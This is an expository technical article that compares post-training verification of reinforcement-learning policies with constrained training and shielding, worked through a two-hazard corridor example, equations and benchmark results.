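# Verifying a reinforcement-learning agent after training, or constraining its training: procedures, guarantees and costs

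## Agents, environment models and the two routes to a safety claim

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with the next situation. Over many repetitions it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. It has to discover which actions work by trying them, because no teacher shows it the right action and an action's consequences may arrive much later. Programs trained this way play Go and chess better than any person, and engineers have applied the method to driving, manufacturing and healthcare.

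An agent can earn high reward and still be unsafe. An agent that learns by trying actions will try some harmful ones. Developers can penalise those, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent acting on the best of its knowledge may choose an unsafe action. Anyone who wants to use such an agent to control a car or a drug dose therefore needs a separate argument for its safety, and there are two main ways to get one. Developers can limit what the agent may do while it learns or runs, or they can let it learn freely and then check the trained agent against a mathematical model of its environment. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) hold in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* that the second way gives guarantees that are no weaker.

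### Decision processes and policies

The standard description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a rule giving the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A state must therefore include everything from the past that affects what happens next, so a car's state must include its speed as well as its position. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, often with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

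A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network that takes the state as a list of numbers and produces a score for each action. A deterministic policy chooses the action with the highest score, while a probabilistic policy converts the scores into probabilities and samples an action from them. Once training stops, the policy is a fixed mathematical function.

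As a small example, an agent in a corridor must pass two dangerous places, A and B, to reach the exit. It starts at A. At each place it can go fast, with a 0.05 probability of crashing, or slow, with a 0.01 probability. If it doesn't crash, it advances from A to B or from B to the exit. The run ends when the agent crashes or reaches the exit. The reward favours speed. With two options at each of two places, there are four deterministic policies.

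### What "model-free" does and does not mean

An environment model is a mathematical description of which states can follow from each state and action, with probabilities where known. The paragraph above gives the whole model for the corridor. An agent with this model could calculate its route.

Model-free training does not use the environment model. The agent runs the corridor repeatedly and learns which actions earn more reward, without estimating the 0.05 or the 0.01. In Q-learning, one of the oldest such methods, it stores an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and adjusts an estimate slightly after every step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer method, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, while limiting how much each update can change the network.

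"Model-free" describes only how an agent is trained, so the finished agent can still be analysed with a model of its environment. If the corridor agent ends up always going fast, combining that policy with the environment model leaves no choices: from A the agent crashes with probability 0.05 and reaches B with probability 0.95, and so on to the exit. The result is a purely random process, the induced Markov chain, which anyone can analyse without knowing how the policy was produced. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward out of their verification problem because it has no bearing on what a finished policy will do.

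Verifying a trained agent still requires someone to write down a model of its environment. Sometimes the model exists before training begins. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds a simulator from a Markov decision process written for Storm, a program that computes probabilities in such models. The agent trains in the simulator and sees only samples. Storm then checks the trained network against the original process, including its probabilities. In other cases the agent has learned from a physical system or from a simulator that nobody can express as equations, so model-free training has only postponed the modelling work.

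### Unsafe states, the closed loop and the horizon

A safety claim has to specify which states are unsafe. In the corridor, the only unsafe state is the crash. Bacci and colleagues use the example of adaptive cruise control, in which the agent's car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. At every step the agent either accelerates or decelerates at 1 metre per second squared. A state is unsafe if the distance to the car in front is zero or less. An agent that always brakes is trivially safe but useless, so the reward encourages staying close.

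In this example, no single press of the accelerator is a crash. The danger comes from accelerating too long, and by the time the gap is small it may be too late to brake. So it is not enough to examine the network by itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise checks from multi-step ones. A step-wise check asks whether the policy ever picks a forbidden action for inputs in some region, such as "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead and the sensors are somewhat noisy. It needs no environment model, and its tools are the most mature in the field. But a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so a policy that passes at every step can still reach an unsafe state after many steps. A multi-step check therefore examines the closed loop, in which the policy and its environment act on each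 other over time.

"Over time" needs a number too. The horizon is the number of steps over which someone claims safety. Bacci and Parker pose the verification problem as follows: for every possible starting state, show that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *k* steps is at most some threshold. Write $F_k(s)$ for that probability when the agent starts in state *s*, and $P(s,s')$ for the probability that the closed loop moves from *s* to *s'*. Then

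$$F_k(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe}\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is safe and } k=0\\ \sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,F_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In words, the risk from here is the average of the risks from wherever the next step leads. For the corridor, start at the end and work back. An agent that always goes slow has a risk of 0.01 at B. At A it can crash at once, or survive and face B:

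- always slow: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199
- always fast: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975

Going fast at one place and slow at the other has a total risk of 0.0595, in either order. With a threshold of 0.05 on total risk, only the always-slow policy passes. All four policies would pass if the same threshold applied to each step separately, because a single fast step carries a risk of exactly 0.05.

Small risks add up as the horizon grows. In a corridor with a hundred such places, the always-slow agent would crash with probability of about 0.63, and in an endless one it would be certain to crash eventually. Könighofer and colleagues explain that this is why probabilistic claims usually come with a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. A claim for unlimited time makes most sense where the unsafe states are impossible to reach, not just unlikely. Bacci and colleagues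 set this standard, calling a system safe only if no trajectory enters an unsafe state, for any starting state and any disturbance that the model allows. Every policy in the corridor is unsafe by that standard, since even a slow passage can end in a crash. A comparison of guarantees therefore has to distinguish this meaning of "safe" from the probabilistic one.

### The first route: limiting the agent

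Könighofer and colleagues sort the methods for safer reinforcement learning into three groups: reward shaping, constrained training and shielding. Reward shaping changes the reward, for example by subtracting points for a crash. This is simple, but a large enough reward for something else, such as speed, can outweigh the penalty. Constrained training and shielding go further, and they work quite differently from each other.

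In constrained training, each step has a reward and a separate cost that represents harm. The agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. In the corridor example, a crash could have a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. Expected cost would then equal the probability of a crash, and a limit of 0.05 would exclude every deterministic policy except the slow one. The limit applies to an average over many runs. Nothing blocks a particular bad action, so any caution must come from the policy the agent learned.

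A shield is a component, computed from an environment model, that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs. It can either give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning, aiming for safety during learning as well as afterwards, however slowly the agent learns. The guarantee depends very little on the learning algorithm. If a shield forbids going fast at A and at B, the crash probability is 0.0199 even if the network would go fast every time without the shield. The learner can be model-free here too, since only the shield needs the model. But the safety claim covers the agent and its shield together, so it no longer holds if someone removes the shield.

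Usage varies in the literature. Bacci and Parker, for instance, use "constrained or safe RL" for methods that produce provably safe policies, typically by confining training to safe exploration. That family is broader than training under a cost limit, and "provably safe" is too strong a description for many methods that use a cost limit.

### The second route: checking the finished policy

Post-training verification checks a finished policy without changing how it was trained. Given an environment model and a specification of what must not happen, it tries to prove that the closed loop of policy and environment model meets the specification, or to bound the probability that it does not. A run may end with a proof, with a counterexample showing a concrete way for the agent to reach an unsafe state, or with neither.

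Researchers now use this route well beyond toy problems. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to a policy trained to choose treatments for sepsis in intensive care. Analysis of the induced Markov chain also exposed a weakness in the policy's decisions, which relied mainly on a single input, the total dose of intravenous fluid over the preceding four hours. *COOL-MC* (2026), a separate paper on the same tool, similarly analyzes policies that plan maintenance for a network of bridges.

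Verification assesses an agent but does not make it safe. If the corridor agent has learned to go fast, a correct verification run will return 0.0975, and the developer will still have no agent safe enough to deploy.

### The claim of 2021

Bacci and colleagues make the strongest statement in favour of the second route at the end of the introduction to the 2021 paper. They propose training agents with "any, possibly model-free, RL technique" and then verifying them against a model of the environment. Each successful verification certifies that the agent is "safe w.r.t. a model". They write that the resulting guarantees are "equivalent to (or stronger than)" those obtained by training an agent for safety or forcing safe behaviour on it, and that this approach doesn't constrain the agent or its training.

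This is a claim about a whole field, and the paper's experiments do not test it. They compare ways of verifying PPO-trained agents on three control problems and include no shielded or constrained agents. The claim rests on five cited works. Two concern shields, one uses barrier functions (functions used to keep a system inside a safe region), and two cover training agents to satisfy formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. None of the five covers training under a limit on expected cost, so the claim is an extrapolation for constrained training in that sense.

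It is also unclear how strong the rival guarantees are supposed to be. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021), a doctoral thesis finished the same year, repeats the claim. Its literature review introduces shielding and safe reinforcement learning as methods that pursue a safe agent "despite not providing formal guarantees", but later describes a shielded agent as acting safely "by construction". The claim is almost empty if these methods provide no formal guarantees, since any formal guarantee is at least as strong as none, but it has real content if a shielded agent is safe by construction. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) supports the second description, giving a strict formal guarantee at training and test time, provided that the part of the environment relevant to safety is known.

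Comparing the two routes fairly requires using the same environment model, unsafe states and horizon for both, and specifying which period the guarantee covers. In the corridor, a verified agent that always goes slow and an agent whose shield forbids going fast both crash with probability 0.0199 once deployed. But they may crash at different rates during training, which does no damage in a simulator but can elsewhere. Over a thousand training runs, an agent that goes fast will crash about 97 times on average before verification, compared with about 20 times for one that trains behind the shield.

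## What constrained training guarantees

To state the aim of constrained training exactly, write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, $c_t$ for the cost at step *t*, and *d* for the limit on expected total cost. The agent's task is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The discount factor γ makes later costs count for less, and at γ = 1 all costs count equally. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this formulation's popularity partly to convenience, because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward and the same methods can handle both.

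### Expected cost and the probability of a crash

With a cost of 1 for a crash, 0 for everything else and no discounting, expected cost in the corridor equals the probability of a crash. An agent that goes fast at A and slow at B has a crash risk of 0.0595, so it meets a limit of 0.06. Verifying this policy after training, with a threshold of 0.06 and a horizon of two steps, would prove the same statement. An expected-cost limit can therefore be as strong as a verified bound on the probability of failure. Discounting, estimating costs by sampling and optimising only approximately are what weaken it.

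Discounting is the easiest of these to quantify. With γ = 0.99, the always-slow agent in a corridor of a hundred dangerous places has a crash probability of 0.63 but an expected discounted cost of only 0.44, because later crashes count for less. In the endless corridor, the agent is certain to crash, yet its expected discounted cost is 0.50, so it would satisfy a limit of 0.51.

The guarantee also depends on how cost is defined. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of failure, although a suitable cost can make the first imply the second. If every unsafe step adds at least 1 to an undiscounted total, the probability of ever being unsafe cannot exceed the expected total, so a limit of 0.06 caps that probability at 6%. Many benchmarks add a cost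 for every step the agent spends in a hazard, and the total for one run can reach the hundreds. A common benchmark limit is 25, which does not cap the probability of failure because a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

### The exact solution when the model is known

For a finite environment with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy that meets the limit. It maximises a weighted sum of unknowns under constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns here are the policy's occupancy measure rather than its action probabilities. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) defines this measure as the expected number of visits to each pair of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these expected numbers.

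Suppose the corridor agent earns one point for each place where it goes fast. Writing $x$ for expected visits, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & x_{A,\text{fast}}+x_{B,\text{fast}}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{A,\text{fast}}+x_{A,\text{slow}}=1\\
& x_{B,\text{fast}}+x_{B,\text{slow}}=0.95\,x_{A,\text{fast}}+0.99\,x_{A,\text{slow}}\\
& 0.05\,(x_{A,\text{fast}}+x_{B,\text{fast}})+0.01\,(x_{A,\text{slow}}+x_{B,\text{slow}})\le d
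\end{aligned}$$

with no $x$ below zero. The first constraint puts the agent at A once per run. The second lets it reach B only as often as it survives A, and the third is the cost limit. To recover the policy, divide the visits to each action by all visits to that state, as *DOPE* (2021) describes.

With *d* = 0.05, the best policy goes fast at A with probability 0.76 and always goes slow at B, which makes the crash probability exactly 0.05. It has to act at random because the only deterministic policy within the limit, always going slow, earns no reward. The crash risk is 0.0595 in the 76% of runs in which the agent goes fast at A and 0.0199 in the rest, so the policy meets the limit on average but exceeds it in most runs.

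Solving the constrained problem exactly involves no sampling error, so the guarantee is as good as the environment model. But it requires a complete model, which model-free training is meant to avoid, and the number of unknowns grows with the number of states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes exact solution as intractable for large or continuous environments, which include those of most robots.

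### The Lagrangian method

Most model-free methods replace the hard limit with an adjustable penalty. They introduce a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the price of one unit of cost, and then repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy several times and estimate its expected cost.
2. Change the multiplier to $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$, where α is a step size. The price rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls while cost is below it.
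3. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.

Suppose the agent in the corridor finds the best policy for the current λ in every round, with a limit of 0.05 and α = 100. At λ = 0 it always goes fast and crashes with probability 0.0975. This exceeds the limit by 0.0475, so λ rises by 4.75. Going slow isn't the better policy until λ passes 25, which takes six rounds at nearly twice the permitted risk. The agent then goes slow everywhere and its risk drops to 0.0199, so λ falls by about 3 per round and the agent soon goes fast again. From then on it mostly switches back and forth. The average risk over many rounds approaches 0.05, because any lasting excess would drive λ up without end. But a developer deploys the policy from one round, and that policy's risk may be 0.0199 or 0.0975.

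Real learners swing less sharply because they change their policies gradually and can act at random, but they still swing for the same reason. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to these oscillations. In control engineering terms, the multiplier is an integral controller, which reacts late because it responds to the accumulated excess. They added terms for the present excess and its rate of change, which damp the swings.

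Step 1 introduces sampling error. For a policy with a true risk of 0.0595, an estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.0075. Distinguishing this risk from a limit of 0.06 with reasonable confidence would take roughly 900,000 runs. Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 1,000 contains no crash about 90% of the time, and when that happens the multiplier falls.

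Achiam and colleagues note that the Lagrangian method guarantees only that the policy at convergence satisfies the limit, not the policies along the way. Even this guarantee assumes idealised optimisation. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) write in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that, with neural networks, the Lagrangian is a way of optimising and does not guarantee that average cost will meet the limit.

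### Bounds that hold during training

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, was meant to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. At each update it looks for the policy with the best predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. It makes these predictions from runs of the old policy, so they are reliable only for policies that behave similarly. CPO therefore searches within a trust region, a set of policies whose average divergence from the old one (a measure of how much the action probabilities differ) is at most δ. If the agent solves this problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

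$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The advantage term ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking one action under the new policy and then following the old one. The bound measures overshoot from the limit rather than from the previous policy's cost, so overshoots don't add up from one update to the next.

The numbers are less attractive. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the second term is

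$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 1}{0.01^2}\approx 1400.$$

If a step can cost at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The theorem thus allows an overshoot fourteen times the largest possible total. In the corridor, where the fast and slow actions differ in risk by 0.04, setting ε = 0.04 still gives an overshoot of 56, even though the constrained quantity is a probability. To reduce the overshoot to 1 with ε = 1, δ would have to be two million times smaller, about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and training would make almost no progress. Without discounting, the denominator is zero and there is no bound.

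The theorem does not cover the algorithm as Achiam and colleagues ran it, and they were open about this gap. They derived a stricter update that never exceeds the limit, but did not use it because its steps would be too small. The working algorithm also replaces the reward and cost functions with linear approximations and estimates everything from samples. It includes a recovery step for policies that exceed the limit and, in most of the experiments, an extra safety margin in the cost.

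Mestres and colleagues published a newer kind of bound in November 2026. At every update, their method takes the change to the network that would improve reward fastest and picks the closest change that keeps the estimated constraint under control. It can limit the probability of a collision directly. If the first policy is safe, with high probability any constraint violation stays below a fixed level throughout training. That level depends on the bias of the estimates plus an error that shrinks as the agent collects more runs per update.

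This improves on a bound of 1,400, but it takes a great deal of data. If the network has 10,000 parameters, each component of the gradient estimate is at most 1 in absolute value, and the developer wants 95% confidence over 1,000 updates with an error tolerance of 0.01, the formula requires about four billion runs per update. The guarantee also requires a limit on how quickly the constraint's gradient can change, which is hard to establish for a neural network in an unknown environment. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their robot experiments don't meet all the assumptions.

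### Single runs and rare failures

Even a perfectly enforced limit on expected cost restricts single runs only loosely. A limit of 25 guarantees only that at most one run in ten costs 250 or more, since a larger share of such runs would by itself push the average over the limit. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that costs nothing in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, but one run in ten costs four times that limit.

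An agent can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed it in its worst episodes. In one experiment, agents were trained with five standard methods on three simulated navigation tasks, and each finished policy was run for 100 episodes. On the easiest task, CPO had an average cost of 19 against a limit of 25, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. It also earned little reward. Three other methods earned far more, but their average costs of 47 to 52 exceeded the limit. Across the three tasks, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

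Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes. On the navigation tasks, reward collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came within the limit. On simulated running tasks, several methods kept the worst tenth within the limit and still earned good reward. The outcome seems to depend on whether an agent can reliably be both safe and successful in the environment. But all the successes were on running tasks and all the failures on navigation tasks, so the experiments can't rule out other explanations.

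*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with stricter formulations, in which the total cost of a run must stay below the limit with probability one, even during training. Most methods in use, and most of the benchmark evidence, concern limits on the average cost.

### How often constrained agents exceed the limit

In the 2017 experiments, simulated robots ran in circles inside a boundary or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline often over- or under-corrected. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 made the baseline satisfy the constraint on the simplest robot, but could substantially reduce its reward.

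The broadest recent test is *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with seven safety methods, and with ordinary PPO for comparison, for 500 million steps with ten random seeds each. They called a final policy safe if its cost, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes, was below 25. The table shows how many of the eight tasks each method finished with a safe policy.

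| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| FOCOPS (trust region) | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| P3O (growing penalty) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| CRPO (alternates reward and cost steps) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| PPOSauté (remaining budget added to the state) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
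| Ordinary PPO | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Across the seven safety methods, 57 of 168 combinations of method, task and level ended above the limit, or about one in three. The plain Lagrangian method exceeded the limit least often, though its rewards were low. This result slightly overstates the method's effect, because ordinary PPO, which has no safety constraint, also stayed under the limit on two of the Level 1 tasks.

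An agent can finish training within its cost limit after exceeding it earlier. Tomilin and colleagues examined the training of four methods. On a task where a simulated humanoid must run below a speed limit, all four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O's overshoot on this task, averaged over the whole of training, was larger than the limit itself. On two of the navigation tasks, all four methods noticeably exceeded the limit.

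Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured how much of training agents spend above the limit. They combined four learning algorithms with different multiplier rules on two simulated driving tasks. Agents exceeded the limit for 55% to 81% of training with the classical rule, 45% to 73% with the PID rule, and 29% to 71% with the paper's own rule, which also estimates and cancels disturbances.

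Two smaller results from late 2026 support the same conclusion. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) plots cost under limits of 1.5 and 2.0, and one baseline still had a cost of about 150 on a parking task late in training. On a simulated racing task in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), one of three runs of a PID method ended within the limit, compared with both runs of an ordinary Lagrangian method. These samples are too small to rank the methods.

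Tetteh and Fleming found that Lagrangian agents reached about twice the cost limit on a navigation task, while most of those in *CRAX* complied. The *CRAX* agents trained for 500 times as many steps, which may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differed. The training method alone is poor evidence that a particular agent meets its limit. Judging such a claim requires measuring the cost on the finished policy, preferably with the worst episodes reported as well as the average.

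### Training without an environment model

The main advantage of constrained training is that it needs no environment model. The developer only has to recognise harm when it happens and attach a cost to it. Developers can therefore use it on physical systems and simulators that nobody can express as equations, which exact verification methods can't handle. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then ran them, without further training, on a humanoid robot and a small drone. *TraCeS* (2025) removes the need for a cost at each step by training agents on labels that mark a whole run, or the first part of one, as acceptable or not.

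A model-free agent learns which actions are harmful mostly by taking them. Tomilin and colleagues give this as the reason every method they examined broke the limit on the two navigation tasks. On a physical robot, those violations are the accidents the limit was supposed to prevent. The *TraCeS* paper lists unsafe runs early in training among its method's limitations, and mentions safety filters as a complementary technique with stronger guarantees during training.

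## What training with a shield guarantees

A shield blocks harmful actions before the agent can try them, so its designer must know in advance which actions are dangerous. The guarantee depends on whether the shield uses only the environment model's list of possible transitions or also their probabilities.

### Computing an absolute shield

An absolute shield keeps the agent out of unsafe states whatever the environment does. To compute one, designers treat the environment as an opponent. After each action by the agent, the opponent picks the next state from those the model allows, and the agent loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. This is a safety game, and Könighofer and colleagues describe how to solve it by working backwards:

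1. Start with the set of unsafe states.
2. Add every state from which the opponent can force the agent into the set on the next step, whichever action the agent picks.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In symbols, let $U$ be the unsafe states and $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ the states that can follow action *a* in state *s*. Then

$$D_0=U,\qquad D_{i+1}=D_i\cup\{\,s:\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\cap D_i\neq\emptyset\ \text{for every action } a\,\}.$$

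A finite model has a finite number of states to add, so the search always ends, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the model. In every state outside the final set, *D*, the agent has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie outside *D*, and the shield allows exactly these actions. With the shield on, the states outside *D* therefore form an invariant, a set that the system cannot leave once inside. This guarantee has no time limit and holds for any policy, including the random one at the start of training.

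Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and every valve setting has to last at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, 6 litres may flow in before it can close the valve again, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away after the valve closes. The whole game has 602 states.

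Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield for avoiding bad states stays valid as long as its model contains every transition that can occur. The model does not need to include the transitions' probabilities. Extra transitions only make the shield stricter, but a missing one can void the guarantee. The result holds even for agents that cannot observe the full state, in which case the shield tracks all the states the agent might be in.

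The corridor has no absolute shield, because the agent can crash even when it goes slowly. The first round of the search adds both places to the set, which leaves the agent without a safe action. In such cases, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement and accepting some probability of failure.

### Offering safe actions or overwriting unsafe ones

A pre-shield lists the safe actions in advance, and a post-shield overwrites the agent's unsafe choices. They keep the agent equally safe but affect learning differently.

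A pre-shield in effect removes some actions from the environment. The result is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm that is certain to find the best policy in any such process will also find the best policy the shield allows. Alshiekh and colleagues make this argument on the condition that the agent can see any memory the shield keeps, such as how long the valve has been open. The shield must also stay the same throughout training. Learners that use neural networks often have no convergence guarantee, and a shield does not give them one. In practice, the algorithm must also accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of PPO and deep Q-learning (the neural-network form of Q-learning) do.

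A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that is already trained. But during training, the agent may receive a reward for an action it didn't choose. Suppose the corridor agent picks "fast", the shield executes "slow", and the environment returns the reward for going slow. If the agent credits that reward to "fast", it learns that the two actions are equally good, which is true only while the shield is on. If it records a penalty for "fast" instead, it learns to avoid the action, but the final policy isn't guaranteed never to choose it. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed. The convergence argument still applies, as long as the shield always picks replacements by the same rule.

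Alshiekh and colleagues also tried a variant in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions from one step.

### Experiments with absolute shields

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded agents on five tasks. Computing a shield took two seconds or less wherever they stated the time.

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Learning with the shield |
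|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with bombs | 2 s | Faster |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 s | Faster, but the best path only in one variant |
| Car driving around a block | 2 s | Faster |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Not stated | No change |
| Water tank | Under 1 s | Much faster |

The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the 15×9 grid, only agents that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones learned the best path. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties learned a worse path. Penalties also failed to replace a shield in the 9×9 grid, where an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward.

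*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduced MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid tasks with slippery tiles and hostile agents, which automatically generates the environment model that the paper's software uses to compute a shield. In one task, the agent must reach a goal while an adversary patrols the grid. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 if caught, and loses 0.01 per step. Over five runs, agents with an absolute shield quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. Unshielded agents never learned to avoid it effectively, and the number of catches rose steadily throughout training.

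Könighofer and colleagues ran a similar test with a delivery drone and a second drone that tries to collide with it. Here the unshielded agent did eventually learn to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded agent, but the shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time and without a single collision. They attribute the speed-up to the shield handling collision avoidance, which is the hard part of the task. The *Seaquest* result is consistent with this explanation, since the shield there enforced only two simple rules about when to surface. All these environments are small or have a simple safety rule, so their computation times are a poor guide to harder cases.

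### Probabilistic shields

Where no action is free of risk, a shield can allow actions whose risk is low enough. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced this idea. For each state and action, the designer computes the lowest probability of failure that the agent could still achieve after taking that action:

$$\mathrm{risk}_k(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,m_{k-1}(s'),\qquad m_k(s)=\min_a\,\mathrm{risk}_k(s,a).$$

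Here $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving from *s* to *s'* after action *a*, and *k* is the horizon. *m* is always 1 in an unsafe state and is 0 in a safe state with no steps left. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ.

This calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on. In the corridor, the risks are:

- fast at A: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595
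- slow at A: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199
- fast at B: 0.05
- slow at B: 0.01

With a threshold of 0.06, the shield allows every action, so an agent that always goes fast crashes with probability 0.0975. The shield permits going fast at A because the total risk would stay within the threshold if the agent then went slow at B, but it also permits going fast at B. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks going fast at A but still allows it at B, so the total risk is 0.0595, which is still above the threshold.

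Longer tasks can make the gap far wider. In a corridor of a hundred places, a shield that looks one step ahead with a threshold of 0.05 would let an agent go fast everywhere and crash with probability 0.994.

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and explain why they accept it. A shield could instead track the risks the agent has already taken, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. It could also forbid any action that would break the limit if the agent kept repeating it, but that often leaves no allowed action, even when safe policies exist. Pranger and Könighofer use the same definition of risk, yet write that their shields provably enforce the threshold. For thresholds above zero, this is true only of individual decisions. With a threshold of zero and an unlimited horizon, as in the patrolling-adversary task, the guarantee covers the whole run, because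 every action the shield allows leads to a state from which the agent can still avoid all risk.

A single decision can also exceed the threshold, because an agent may reach a state where every action is too risky. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows only the least risky actions. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) mainly uses a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available. This always leaves the agent at least one action but puts no fixed cap on the risk.

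Probabilistic shields reduce accidents in practice. In a MiniGridSafe cliff task where the agent slips with probability 0.1, Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. With either shield, agents fell into the lava only a few times and earned high rewards early, while unshielded agents kept falling throughout training. In another drone experiment, Könighofer and colleagues gave the wind a 5% chance of displacing the drone and computed shields for a horizon of 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. But agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of zero, which had to fly around a building. Jansen and colleagues reported that shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn Pac-Man and a task with service robots.

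Computing the risk of every action in every state can be slow. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues cite a shield for a Pac-Man-like setting that took about six hours to compute for a horizon of 10 steps. Their method computes risks during play, and only for the states the agent could reach next. In a two-player version of *Snake*, each computation took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps, though the time grew exponentially beyond that. The method suits tasks in which the agent has time between decisions or can safely wait.

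### A strict limit on total risk

Court and colleagues solve the problem of accumulating risk by giving the agent a risk budget. They first compute, for every state *s*, an upper bound β(*s*) on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The bound must not underestimate this probability, so they use a version of the standard calculation that approaches the true value from both above and below. In the corridor, β is 0.0199 at A, 0.01 at B, 0 at the exit and 1 after a crash.

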